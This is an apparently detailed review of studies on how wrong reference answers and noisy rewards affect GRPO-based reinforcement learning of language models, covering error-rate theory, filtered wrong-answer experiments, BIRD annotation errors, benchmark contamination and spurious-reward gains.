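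The effect of a flip also depends on whether it applies to a whole group of rollouts or only one. Gupta and Joshi report a study by Plesner in which flipping up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within two points of the clean run, whereas flipping 10% of individual rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO's formula may explain the difference. If all eight rollouts are correct and the whole group flips, the rewards are still equal and the policy does not change. If only one flips, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 for a correct answer. A wrong reference applies to the whole group, so in this respect it resembles the milder error.

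Not every model is this tolerant. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments when they flipped 30% of the questions.

### References that the policy never matches

Under GRPO, a wrong reference that no rollout matches, like the 15 in the cube example, also has no effect on the policy, even if nobody finds the error.

How often a wrong reference produces an update depends on how often the policy gives the same wrong answer. If it does so 1% of the time, a group of eight samples contains no match in about 92% of cases. At 5% this falls to 66%, and at 25% to 10%. Matches also become rarer if training on other questions makes the policy less likely to make the mistake. But a rare match still produces a large update.

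Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested actual wrong references in *From Exploration to Exploitation*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads both images and text, on two tasks. In the first, the model had to point to the right place on a screenshot. They used 500 training examples and, in some of them, replaced the correct area with a random area of the same size elsewhere on the screen. In the second, the model had to name a pet's breed. They used four training images for each of 37 breeds and replaced some labels with a random wrong breed. The table shows accuracy after ordinary GRPO training.

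| Share of wrong references | Screenshots | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| 0% | 82.2% | 70.7% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| 40% | 79.8% | 68.8% |
| 50% | 76.2% | 68.5% |
| 60% | 75.8% | 67.3% |
| 80% | 72.0% | 64.7% |
| 100% | 71.0% | 54.7% |

With half of the references wrong, the model kept about 48% of its gain from clean references on the screenshots and 81% on the pets. The results with every reference wrong are the best evidence of gating. The model would rarely point to a random patch of a screen, and training only on random patches left the score almost unchanged. Breeds are easier to confuse, so a model that is unsure between two similar cats will sometimes match a wrong label. Training only on wrong labels lowered the pets score by 4.5 points compared with no training.

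The scores are not enough to establish that gating was the cause, because random errors that the policy does match may also cancel out. Xu, Yang and colleagues regard ordinary GRPO as vulnerable to wrong labels and propose a modified version. Still, with up to 40% of references wrong, scores fell by at most 2.4 points on either task.

### The gap between correct and incorrect answers

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give the tolerant view a mathematical form. Take one question, and let p be the probability that the policy answers it incorrectly. Write FNR for the false negative rate and FPR for the false positive rate. A correct answer earns the reward with probability 1 − FNR and an incorrect one with probability FPR, so the average reward is

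q = (1 − p)(1 − FNR) + p × FPR = (1 − FNR) − J × p

where J = 1 − FPR − FNR is Youden's index. Since every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)).

In a large group, the expected advantages under GRPO are therefore

correct answer: ((1 − FNR) − q) / σ = J × p / σ

incorrect answer: (FPR − q) / σ = −J × (1 − p) / σ

Subtracting the second from the first leaves J/σ. This is the average gap in advantage between a correct and an incorrect answer.

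The cube's eight rollouts provide a check. With 12 as the reference, J is 1 and σ is 0.484, so the gap is 2.07, which matches the distance between +0.77 and −1.29 apart from rounding. With 10 as the reference, the error rates are 100% and 67%, so J is −0.67. Since σ is 0.433, the gap is −1.54, and the negative sign means that the update favours incorrect answers.

The next step is to turn the gap into a rate of learning. The policy sets p through an internal score z, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a higher z makes an incorrect answer more likely. An incorrect rollout moves z in proportion to its advantage times 1 − p, and a correct one in proportion to its advantage times −p. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives an average change proportional to −p(1 − p) × J/σ. A small change in z then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Together, these give

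dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where t is training time and η is the learning rate. Rad and colleagues also analyse questions with several correct and several incorrect lines of reasoning. This adds a positive factor that affects the speed but not the direction.

Every quantity on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines how the share of incorrect answers changes. If J is positive, the share falls towards zero. If J is 0, it stays constant apart from chance fluctuations. If J is negative, it rises until the policy always answers incorrectly. Rad and colleagues call this a phase transition because a small change in the error rates around J = 0 reverses the direction of change.

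Lv and colleagues' result at 50% fits this account, because flipping half of the rewards makes both error rates 50% and J = 0. The Qwen2.5-Math results do not fit it, because coin-toss rewards also have J = 0 and false references have a J of 0 or less, yet training on either raised the score. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to GRPO's limit on each update, but Rad and colleagues calculate that this limit makes almost no difference when the steps are small.

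### Speed and endpoint

The claim behind the paper's title, "rate, not fate", follows from the equation. For any J above 0, p ends at zero, whether J is 1 or 0.1. Noise slows this, but a developer can make up for it with more training. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5.

That estimate holds when about half of the answers are incorrect but becomes too optimistic as the policy improves. Suppose both error rates are 25%, which gives J = 0.5. Solving the equation shows that bringing p from 50% to 10% takes about 2.4 times as long as with clean rewards, and bringing it from 50% to 1% takes about 4.9 times as long. As the policy approaches full accuracy on a question, clean rewards become nearly uniform, so σ shrinks and dividing by it gives the few remaining mistakes more weight. Noise keeps σ large, so those mistakes get much less weight.

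Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python programming problems, where a program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 problems, using eight rollouts per problem, and reversed some of the test verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. The table shows how many of 594 held-out problems the model solved on its first attempt.

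| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved | Change from untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning changes around J = 0, as the theory predicts. A model can still learn something from a verifier that rejects 70% of correct programs, as long as the verifier never accepts an incorrect one.

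The two rows with J = 0.3 show that the kind of error also matters. Rad and colleagues connect this with their formulas for late training, but those predict the opposite order, with faster learning when the false negative rate is zero. The equation explains the result for a model that is usually wrong. At the untrained model's average of about 87% incorrect answers, σ is 0.19 when all errors are false negatives and 0.44 when all are false positives. The gap J/σ is therefore more than twice as large when all errors are false negatives.

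The last row fits the equation less well. For a question at the same average, the equation predicts that the decline at J = −0.1 should begin about 15 times more slowly than the improvement with clean rewards. But the model lost 12.6 points in the time the clean run took to gain 8.0. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer programs that hit the length limit and earn no reward, which would push J down further. A verifier with J just below zero may therefore be much more harmful than the equation implies.

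After 1,410 steps the noisy runs were still behind the clean one. The experiment did not show where the runs would finally settle, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about this. Whether or not the noisy runs would eventually catch up, a developer with a fixed training budget gets a worse model.

The theoretical claim about the endpoint also requires training without the penalty that keeps the policy close to an earlier copy of itself, and Rad and colleagues switched it off for their experiment. With the penalty, p settles where the effect of the rewards balances the effect of the penalty. Noise weakens only the effect of the rewards, so when J is between 0 and 1, the policy ends up less accurate than it would with clean rewards, and more training does not close the gap. The penalty can also prevent total collapse when J is negative.

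### What the equation assumes

Under this equation, a policy that never answers a question correctly cannot learn to do so. In that case p is 1 and p²(1 − p)² is zero, so nothing changes however good the reference is. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training strengthens reasoning the model already has but cannot reliably extend it. The eventual recovery from noise that they predict applies only to questions the policy sometimes gets right.

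The analysis also assumes that the chance of a wrong reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. The random flips in the Python experiment satisfy this by design, but a wrong reference does not, because it causes the same errors each time its question is graded. Every correct answer to that question is marked wrong, so the false negative rate is 100% and J is minus the false positive rate. Since J can't be above zero, the equation never predicts an improvement on that question.

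Tolerance of wrong references therefore has to come from the questions with sound references. If 40% of the references are wrong and each rewards a fifth of the incorrect answers to its question, the average J across the dataset is 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.52, compared with 0.2 when 40% of the questions are flipped. On average, then, a policy should tolerate ordinary wrong references better than the flips Lv and colleagues used. But the equation describes each question separately, so the average matters only if learning from questions with sound references also improves the policy's answers to the others.

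## The view that wrong references damage the trained model

Zhu and Kang made the main challenge to the claim that a model can learn mathematics from references that are all wrong. In March 2026, they argued that many of the references in the best-known experiment were right. They removed these and trained the same model on the rest. On MATH-500, the model scored 9 percentage points lower than one trained on clean references, whereas Shao and colleagues had reported a gap of 5. They also tested mistakes that human annotators had made in BIRD, the database-query dataset, and found losses of about the same size.

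### Making sure the references are wrong

Zhu and Kang filtered Shao and colleagues' set by having GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and GPT-5 judge whether the set's answer matched one. They told GPT-5 to accept differences in form, such as a decimal in place of a root or a number in base 6 written without the subscript. The filter removed the roughly 2,500 problems (16.4%) whose answers GPT-5 judged correct and left 12,769. The last hand inspection found no mistakes in 100 cases, so Zhu and Kang put GPT-5's error rate at 3% or less with 95% confidence. At that rate, at most about 380 of the remaining answers would be correct. The inspection tested GPT-5's judgments, however, so it might have missed valid answers that GPT-5 Pro had left off its list.

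### Training on the filtered set

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model from the original experiment, with GRPO. They sampled 16 rollouts per question, switched off the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, and made three passes over the data. They tested the results on MATH-500 and on two years each of the AIME and AMC competitions. The AIME 2025 and AMC 2024 questions appeared after the model's last update, so it cannot have memorized them.

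With every reference wrong, the model scored 9.0 points below the clean run on MATH-500, 10.0 below it on AIME and 8.5 below it on AMC. A model rewarded for putting any answer in a box matched it or beat it by 1.2 to 5.6 points. The first model had therefore learned nothing useful from the wrong references beyond how to present an answer.

The filtering probably explains only part of the change from a 5-point gap to a 9-point one. When Zhu and Kang varied the share of wrong references, the loss on MATH-500 reached 8.6 points with all of them wrong. If the loss grew in proportion to that share, replacing the remaining correct answers, 16.4% of the set, with wrong ones would add about 1.4 points, roughly a third of the change. The rest could come from the loss growing faster when most references are wrong, or from differences between the two groups' training runs. Training on the filtered and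 unfiltered sets with identical settings would settle this, but the paper's text gives no score for the unfiltered set under the new settings.

A separate run used random integers between 1 and 1,000 as references. Zhu and Kang stopped it after two passes because pilot runs had collapsed, but the model still scored 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. The drop is surprising because a policy should rarely match a random number, and a group with no match produces no update. In the earlier screenshot experiment, training only on random patches of the screen left the score almost unchanged.

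Chance matches with wrong references may explain the collapse. Each training step covered 64 questions with 16 rollouts each, so if one rollout in a thousand matched by chance, there would be about one match per step. That rollout would get an advantage of +3.87, and the other 15 in its group, including any correct ones, would get −0.26. Because the data contained no sound references, nearly all the updates would come from such matches, and with the penalty switched off, nothing would pull the policy back. Zhu and Kang did not test this explanation.

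### Lower rates and longer training

The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong references. It averaged 1.5 points over the five tests when 10% of the references were wrong and 9.8 points when all were wrong. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe.

The 10% result is weak evidence by itself. A loss of 1.5 points is seven or eight questions on MATH-500 and less than one on a 30-question AIME paper, so it could be due to chance. The paper's figures for the same condition also vary slightly, as the three losses reported for the main experiment average 9.2 points over the five tests, not 9.8. The steady decline across all the rates is much less likely to be due to chance.

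Training time mattered too. Zhu and Kang trained both models for 600 steps. The clean run kept improving until about the end, but the run on wholly wrong references peaked at around step 200 and then got worse. A developer who tracked progress on a small set of trustworthy questions could have stopped early and might have lost less than 9 points. Longer training did not make up for these errors, whereas Rad and colleagues predict that it makes up for random ones. Their equation can account for this difference, because J is negative for any question whose wrong reference the policy sometimes matches.

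### More attempts and shorter answers

The damage was greater when the model had several attempts at each question, as measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The clean run beat every other run by 4.6 to 16.6 points. The model trained on wrong references beat the untrained model at k = 1 but fell behind it by up to 6.1 points at higher k.

One question can show how both can happen. Suppose the untrained model gives the right answer 20% of the time and a particular wrong answer 60% of the time. Its most likely answer is wrong, but it has an 83% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. If training rewards the wrong answer and the right answer's share falls to 5%, that chance drops to 34%. The model's most likely answer has not changed, so a test that scores only this answer would show no damage. Learning to box its answers can also raise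 the same model's score on other questions.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained Qwen3 8B on short Python tasks and, with a set probability, reversed all the test results for a group of rollouts. At a flip rate of 40%, the share of tasks solved on the first attempt fell from 81.4% to 75.6%, but the share solved at least once in 16 attempts matched the run without flips. Random flips seem to have made the model less reliable without taking away answers it could already find, whereas wrong references from the model's own mistakes did take some away.

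The responses also became shorter. On AIME, the average length fell from 1,343 tokens with clean references to 932 when all the references were wrong, and it fell by 76 tokens when 10% were wrong. Across the tests, models trained on wrong references wrote 5.2% to 23.9% less than the model trained on clean references. Zhu and Kang interpret this as a sign of weaker reasoning. The lower scores fit that interpretation, but length is indirect evidence, since a model can also write less because it has stopped checking answers that were already right.

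### Human errors in BIRD

The mathematics experiment used wrong answers that a model had produced, so its results might not carry over to the mistakes people make. Zhu and Kang therefore trained a policy on the 600 question-query pairs from BIRD that they had audited, once with the original references and once after correcting the 62% that contained errors. The policy could run a query, see the result and revise the query before submitting. It received a reward of 1 if its final query returned the same result as the reference query, 0 if it did not, and −1 if it left out the required tags around its solution.

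Zhu and Kang repeated the comparison with five models from four developers, ranging from 32 billion to 685 billion parameters. The test questions also had to be corrected, since models would otherwise lose points for correct queries. They used 498 BIRD questions that the company Arcwise had already reviewed. Arcwise had changed 161 of them, and two of the paper's authors checked the changes and agreed with them.

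All five models did worse after training on the original references, by between 5.7 and 12.1 points, or about 28 to 60 of the 498 questions. These differences are large, but the five models shared the same 600 training pairs and the same test, so they are not five independent samples of human error.

The comparison also combines the two effects of a wrong reference, reinforcing a mistake and wasting a question. If the faulty references only wasted questions, training on the original set would amount to training on the 228 pairs that needed no correction. Zhu and Kang do not report a run on only those pairs. Such a run would show how much of the loss came from reinforced mistakes and whether developers could delete faulty items, which is much less work than correcting them.

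File names in the paper's appendix suggest that the corrected set had 588 items rather than 600, although losing 12 items would hardly favor it. A faulty query can also return the right rows by chance on a particular database, and it then rewards correct rollouts. The share of pairs that gave wrong rewards may therefore have been lower than 62%, which would make the size of the loss more striking.

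BIRD remains an extreme case, because its error rate is several times what the audits found in most other collections and the 600 pairs provided fewer than 100 training steps. *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), a post by the investment firm Bridgewater's AI group, AIA Labs, defends 50% as a reasonable noise rate to study, citing what researchers had found in text-to-SQL data. The rate is reasonable for text-to-SQL, but that does not show it is typical elsewhere. The post is not independent support, since Bridgewater part-funded the study and Kang is affiliated with the group. It announces the release of the filtered data, trained models and training scripts, which other researchers would need to repeat the work.

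### Moderate error rates

Researchers who argue that training tolerates wrong references can accept these results and still reply that few developers would train on data that is mostly wrong. Their claim matters most at error rates of about 10% to 30%. At those rates, the two sides' numbers are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Zhu and Kang's runs with half of the references wrong scored a little more than 3 points below the clean run on MATH-500. Lv and colleagues, whose work supports tolerance, found a drop of slightly less than 4 points on the same test when they flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions.

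Three other groups, including Plesner and colleagues, published relevant experiments in April 2026. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 800 mathematics problems. They distinguished active wrong references, which the policy sometimes produces as its own answer, from inactive ones, which it does not. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiment. They sampled 96 answers to each question and used the most frequent wrong one as the reference.

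| Study | Kind of error | Share of questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang | Model's most common answer, when wrong | 10% | 1.5 points below clean |
| Rahman and colleagues | Model's most frequent wrong answer | Up to 30% | Close to clean in most settings |
| Yang and colleagues | Inactive wrong reference | 30% | 5.8 points below the run with 10% |
| Plesner and colleagues | Whole group flipped at random | Up to 20% | Within 1 point of clean |
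| Plesner and colleagues | Whole group flipped at random | 30% | 2.0 points below clean |

The results for random flips are less certain than they look. At a 20% flip rate, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better. More importantly, Plesner and colleagues redrew the flips each time a question came up, and they acknowledge that this does not represent persistent errors. A wrong reference stays wrong until somebody corrects it, so their experiment does not contradict Zhu and Kang. Gupta and Joshi also reconcile the two camps by the kind of error each studied, since one used random flips and the other used wrong references that follow the model's own errors.

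In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the average score on six mathematics tests fell from 44.5% to 38.7% as the share of inactive references rose from 10% to 30%. This is harder to explain, because inactive references should only waste questions. The untrained model scored 24.8%, so the gain from training shrank by about 30%, while the number of usable questions fell by only 22%. Some of the drop is probably variation between runs, because the MATH-500 score fell by almost 8 points as the share rose from 10% to 30% but did not fall between 30% and 50%.

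Wasting questions does not always hurt training so much. Rahman and colleagues trained a small Qwen mathematics model on just eight problems, and it had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 when its training reward leveled off. A run on 2,048 problems was no better at that step. But Llama models needed 512 or more problems to improve much. If training on database queries also takes many examples, lost examples could explain a good part of the BIRD result.

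### When sound references can compensate

Yang and colleagues found that learning from questions with correct references carries over to questions with wrong ones, at least for a while. In a run where half of the references were wrong, they tracked how often the policy's most common answer was truly correct. Early in training, this share rose about equally for both groups of questions, but later the group with wrong references fell behind.

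They express the competition between the two groups as a drift towards the correct answer on a question whose reference is wrong:

drift = γ(1 − ρ)G_c − ρG_n

Here ρ is the share of wrong references, G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages from sound and wrong references, and γ measures how far an update from a sound question also helps on the others. The drift is positive as long as

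ρ < γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

If the advantages are equally large and updates carry over at half strength (γ = 0.5), correct references outweigh wrong ones as long as fewer than a third of the references are wrong. With γ = 0.25, the limit is a fifth. The tolerable error rate thus falls when the questions have little in common. It rises when the wrong references seldom match anything the policy produces.

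The result also requires that the model initially prefers the correct answer to the wrong reference. Zhu and Kang's mathematics set violates this condition because each wrong reference was the untrained model's most common answer. If the model gave that answer in only 30% of its rollouts, more than 99% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain at least one match. The set is therefore close to a worst case for training, since a copying mistake in an answer key would rarely produce the model's most common answer.

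Rahman and colleagues used a milder selection. They kept only problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so the model could already produce the correct answer to every problem, and often gave it more than any other answer. On a problem that the model solved 15 times in 16, at most about 40% of groups of eight rollouts would at first include one that matched the wrong reference. The milder selection probably explains part of the better tolerance they observed.

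Some of the references they counted as wrong may also have been correct, because they relied on the automatic verifier to decide which answers were wrong, as Shao and colleagues did. If 16.4% of those answers were correct, a nominal error rate of 70% would really be about 59%, and 30% would be about 25%. The correction is small at moderate rates and does not change the conclusion there.

At higher rates the outcome depended on the model and the subject. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the references wrong. Llama models in those subjects and a Qwen model on graph puzzles got worse once half or more were wrong. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, since the Qwen mathematics models were pretrained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text, while graph puzzles are rare in the pretraining data of all these models.

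## Whether the gains come from the references or from the model's earlier training

If pretraining determines how well a model tolerates wrong references, much of the improvement may not have come from the references. A model can know how to solve a problem and still fail a test because it presents the answer badly or succeeds only on some attempts. Training might fix those faults without teaching the model any mathematics. Wrong references would then do little harm, because the model had little to learn from correct ones. Most work on this question tries to explain why Shao and colleagues' model improved when its rewards were assigned by coin toss.

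### Memorized test questions

*Reasoning or Memorization?* examines how models continue questions from several mathematics tests when the questions are cut off partway through. One MATH-500 question asks for how many integers n > 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only the opening words, which do not mention 2²⁴, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word, reasoned through it and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

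The table shows how often two models reproduced the last 40% of a question exactly after seeing the first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B had evidently been trained on much of MATH-500. Given only part of each question's text, it answered 53.6% of MATH-500 correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, it answered 2.0% correctly.

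*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) concludes that spurious rewards lead the model to retrieve memorized answers. It supports this with measurements of perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. As a contaminated model trained on spurious rewards, its perplexity fell on the answers and rose on the questions. This fits recall, although training with true references might also make a model worse at predicting text that doesn't affect the reward, such as the questions.

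### The starting score

Some of the gain may not have required training. Chat models are trained with a template, fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, so its developers had not yet trained it on the template. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that it solved 72.2% of MATH-500 without the template and 21.6 points less with it.

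Shao and colleagues' starting score of 49.4% is close to the lower figure. Their model reached 70.8% when trained with coin-toss rewards, 73.5% with wrong references and 78.5% with true ones. Measured from 72.2%, the gain from true references shrinks from 29.1 points to about 6, and the gain from coin tosses disappears. The same training barely helped the instruct version of the model, which could already use the template.

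This weakens the argument for tolerance. About 21 of the 29 points still did not depend on the references. But if those points only recovered performance lost because of the template, the remaining 8 or so are most of what the model learned, and wrong references put all of them at risk.

In a 2025 blog post, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including Shao and colleagues', and found that most reported starting scores well below those from the Qwen developers or from standardized evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly evaluated. They argue that better prompts, answer extraction and sampling settings could have produced the same gains. They concede that comparing a trained model with an untrained one that sees worked examples in its prompt is not entirely fair, but they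 think that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat a simple change of prompt.

Some of Rahman and colleagues' results also suggest that much of the gain was easy to draw out of the model. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on eight graph puzzles raised its MATH-500 score by 21.0 points, almost exactly the amount that coin-toss rewards added and the template removed. The match is partly luck, since the groups used different prompts and scoring, but eight graph puzzles can hardly have taught the model algebra or geometry.

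Training on eight problems raised the single-attempt accuracy of their smaller mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, by 29.7 points on MATH-500. Its chance of solving a question at least once in 16 attempts rose by only 2.6 points, because the model could already solve nearly all the questions occasionally. On Minerva Math, which Qwen had not memorized, that chance rose by 10.3 points. Recall of test questions therefore can't explain all the gains, although learning to present answers properly could also raise the chance of success within 16 attempts.

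### Newly generated arithmetic

To rule out memorization, *Reasoning or Memorization?* used a program to generate arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from random numbers. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on another 300 of the same length. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Coin-toss rewards and wrong references produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems that faded on ten-step problems. Reversing the rewards made performance collapse.

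This is good evidence that references matter when the model has nothing to recall. But the comparison removes the leakage and also changes the task. The habits that help with competition problems are of little use in long calculations, so spurious rewards might have failed there even if memorization had played no part in the earlier gains.

The correct reward also differed in kind. The answers had many decimal places, so exact matches were too rare to learn from, and the researchers gave partial credit:

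r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where a is the model's answer, b is the reference and ε is a tiny constant. If the reference is 6,490.42, an answer that is off by 0.5 earns about 0.75, and one that is off by 10 still earns about 0.5. A reference used this way gives the model more information than a simple match would.

### A bias toward likely answers

Shao and colleagues instead suggest that training strengthens a useful habit. Qwen2.5-Math models often write their solutions as Python-like code that is never run, and these solutions are more accurate than the rest. Spurious rewards raised the share of such solutions from 65% to over 90%.

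Random rewards do not favor code, so something else in training must. Shao and colleagues point to the limit that GRPO places on each update. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token that starts with a probability of 0.5 earns no credit for increases beyond 0.6. A token that starts at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible, so it never hits the limit. Random rewards can therefore reinforce whatever the model already prefers. The same mechanism could strengthen memorized answers, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* uses it to explain the recall.

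In a 2025 note, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found such a bias in a much simpler setting. They used GRPO to train a policy that chose repeatedly between two options with the same average reward, and the policy drifted toward the option it was more likely to choose at the start. REINFORCE, a standard older algorithm, did not cause this drift.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-toss rewards with and without the limit. The model often improved without it, which should not have happened if the limit caused the gains, and sometimes got worse with it. The limit affected no more than 0.2% of tokens at any point in training, and they calculated that the uncorrected update was at least 17 times as large as the correction. Rad and colleagues' calculation supports this. The bias may well exist in GRPO, but it seems too weak to explain gains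 of 20 points.

### Stronger and weaker models

Chen and colleagues also dispute the contamination account. They gave coin-toss rewards to a Llama model that its developers had trained on a stronger reasoning model's outputs. In one run without the limit on updates, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but then training became unstable and the score collapsed. With the limit, it made gains similar to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, also improved with coin-toss rewards, whereas the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not, even though it may be contaminated too.

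They conclude that what matters is the model's strength on the training problems. Their argument starts with a group of G rollouts, of which n are correct. With true references, the correct rollouts' rewards exceed the group average by a total of n(1 − n/G). Coin tosses misdirect some of this, and the expected loss is

E[loss] = n(G − n)/G

With 16 rollouts, the expected loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The random variation in the loss also shrinks, so a strong model's scores should fluctuate less during training.

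However, n(G − n)/G equals n(1 − n/G). On average, coin tosses remove the entire push toward correct answers, however strong the model is. The formula explains why strong models are disrupted less, but not why they improve.

The new experiments are also weaker evidence against contamination than they seem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the distilled Llama's base model and its teacher were contaminated on MATH-500. The 1.5B model's failure shows that contamination is not enough to produce a gain, but it does not show whether the gains on MATH-500 require contamination.

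### Random rewards as a probe

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, autumn 2026) separates the model's state from the quality of its rollouts. The study used saved versions of OLMo-2 7B from different points in its development. The model's developers first trained it mostly on web text and then, in a phase called mid-training, on a smaller, curated mixture that included task-focused data. The study tested these versions on newly generated arithmetic word problems, which the model could not have memorized.

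Mao and colleagues trained two versions of a model, one from the end of pretraining and one from just after the start of mid-training, on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards. With rollouts written by the earlier version, the later one gained 4.5 points on average over 16 runs and the earlier one 0.6. With rollouts written by the later version, the later one gained 13.7 and the earlier one 2.9. Chen and colleagues' account can't explain these differences, because both versions learned from the same accidental rewards.

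Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one version of the model improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from random tokens, so the instruction must have drawn out behavior the model had already learned, and some of the random updates strengthened it.

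Mao and colleagues then compared true and random rewards at different stages of the model's training. Early in pretraining, neither helped. At the end of pretraining, true rewards raised the score by an average of 79.5 points from a starting score of 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3 points. Just after mid-training began, random rewards alone added 26.8 points. They propose using random rewards to probe how far a model can improve without being told which answers are correct.

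A single run of the probe is unreliable. Four of the eight runs produced nearly all of that 26.8-point average gain. Across the 12 mid-training versions, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three versions. The averages are a safer guide than the best run, because choosing the best run uses the correct answers, which random rewards were meant to exclude.

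Narrow contamination can't fully explain these results, but they support the broader view that earlier training determines the gains. Earlier training may also affect how much harm wrong references appear to do. When reinforcement learning started from the end of pretraining, true rewards produced gains about 75 points larger than random ones did, so a study of reference errors at that stage could find large losses. The same study on a version of the model that improves with random rewards might find far smaller losses. *Mirage or Method?* similarly links several surprising results, including tolerance of inaccurate rewards, to how well the model already suits the task.

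### Wrong references in three subjects

Rahman and colleagues tested this more directly by varying the share of wrong references from 0 to 90%. In mathematics and science, the Qwen models tolerated a higher share of wrong references than the Llama models did. Qwen's tolerance was lower on graph puzzles.

One possible explanation they considered for the pattern was how quickly the training reward leveled off, defined as when it first reached 99% of its highest value. On eight correctly labeled mathematics problems, this took 302 steps for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 170 for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B and 55 for Llama-3.2-3B. Combinations of model and subject that leveled off sooner generally tolerated fewer wrong references. The link is loose, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B took 150 steps on the graph puzzles, where it was fragile, and Qwen2.5-1.5B took 161 in science, where the Qwen models were robust.

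Another candidate explanation was faithfulness, meaning whether a model's written reasoning supports its final answer, even if the answer is wrong. A language model judged this. In mathematics, Llama often reached correct answers through reasoning that did not justify them, which suggests that it had memorized the answers. Its answers were also more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety could not explain its weakness.

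Faithfulness alone did not separate the models in science, where nearly all the reasoning was faithful, or on the puzzles, where Qwen and Llama were about equally faithful. Rahman and colleagues therefore measured variety among the faithful answers only, and in every subject the model with the most variety also generalized best. This measure fits the results they already had, but they did not use it to predict a new model's tolerance. Each measurement also covered only eight questions, with 16 answers to each.

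### Reasoning traces and mathematical text

Rahman and colleagues then tried to make a fragile model tolerant of wrong references by changing its training before reinforcement learning. They trained some copies of the base Llama-3.2-3B on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then trained every copy to imitate solutions to 43,500 problems, either with full reasoning traces or with only the final write-up, and ran GRPO with 70% of the references wrong.

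| Preparation | Result with 70% wrong references |
|---|---|
| Standard instruct model | Flat or falling |
| Final write-ups only | No meaningful gain |
| Reasoning traces only | No meaningful gain |
| Mathematical text, then final write-ups | Modest gain |
| Mathematical text, then reasoning traces | Largest gain |

Their main conclusion is that reasoning traces are necessary and that extra mathematical text amplifies the effect. This fits their experiments with very few problems and with majority-vote rewards. With wrong references, however, traces alone did not help, while mathematical text produced some gain even without traces. For tolerance of wrong references, the mathematical text therefore seems necessary, and the traces seem to amplify its effect.

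The recovery also depended on correct answers. Rahman and colleagues trained the model to imitate 43,500 reasoning traces, all with correct final answers, before training it on the wrong references. They compared the five preparations only with one another, so the experiment shows that a prepared Llama can still improve at 70%, but not how much less it improves than with clean references.

### Setting this against losses at 10%

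Zhu and Kang's average loss of 1.5 points at 10% seems to contradict this tolerance, but their experiment differs from Rahman and colleagues' in several ways.

| | Zhu and Kang | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six Qwen and Llama models, 1.5B to 8B |
| Questions | 12,769, about 3 passes | 2,048, about 15 passes |
| Rollouts per question | 16 | 8 |
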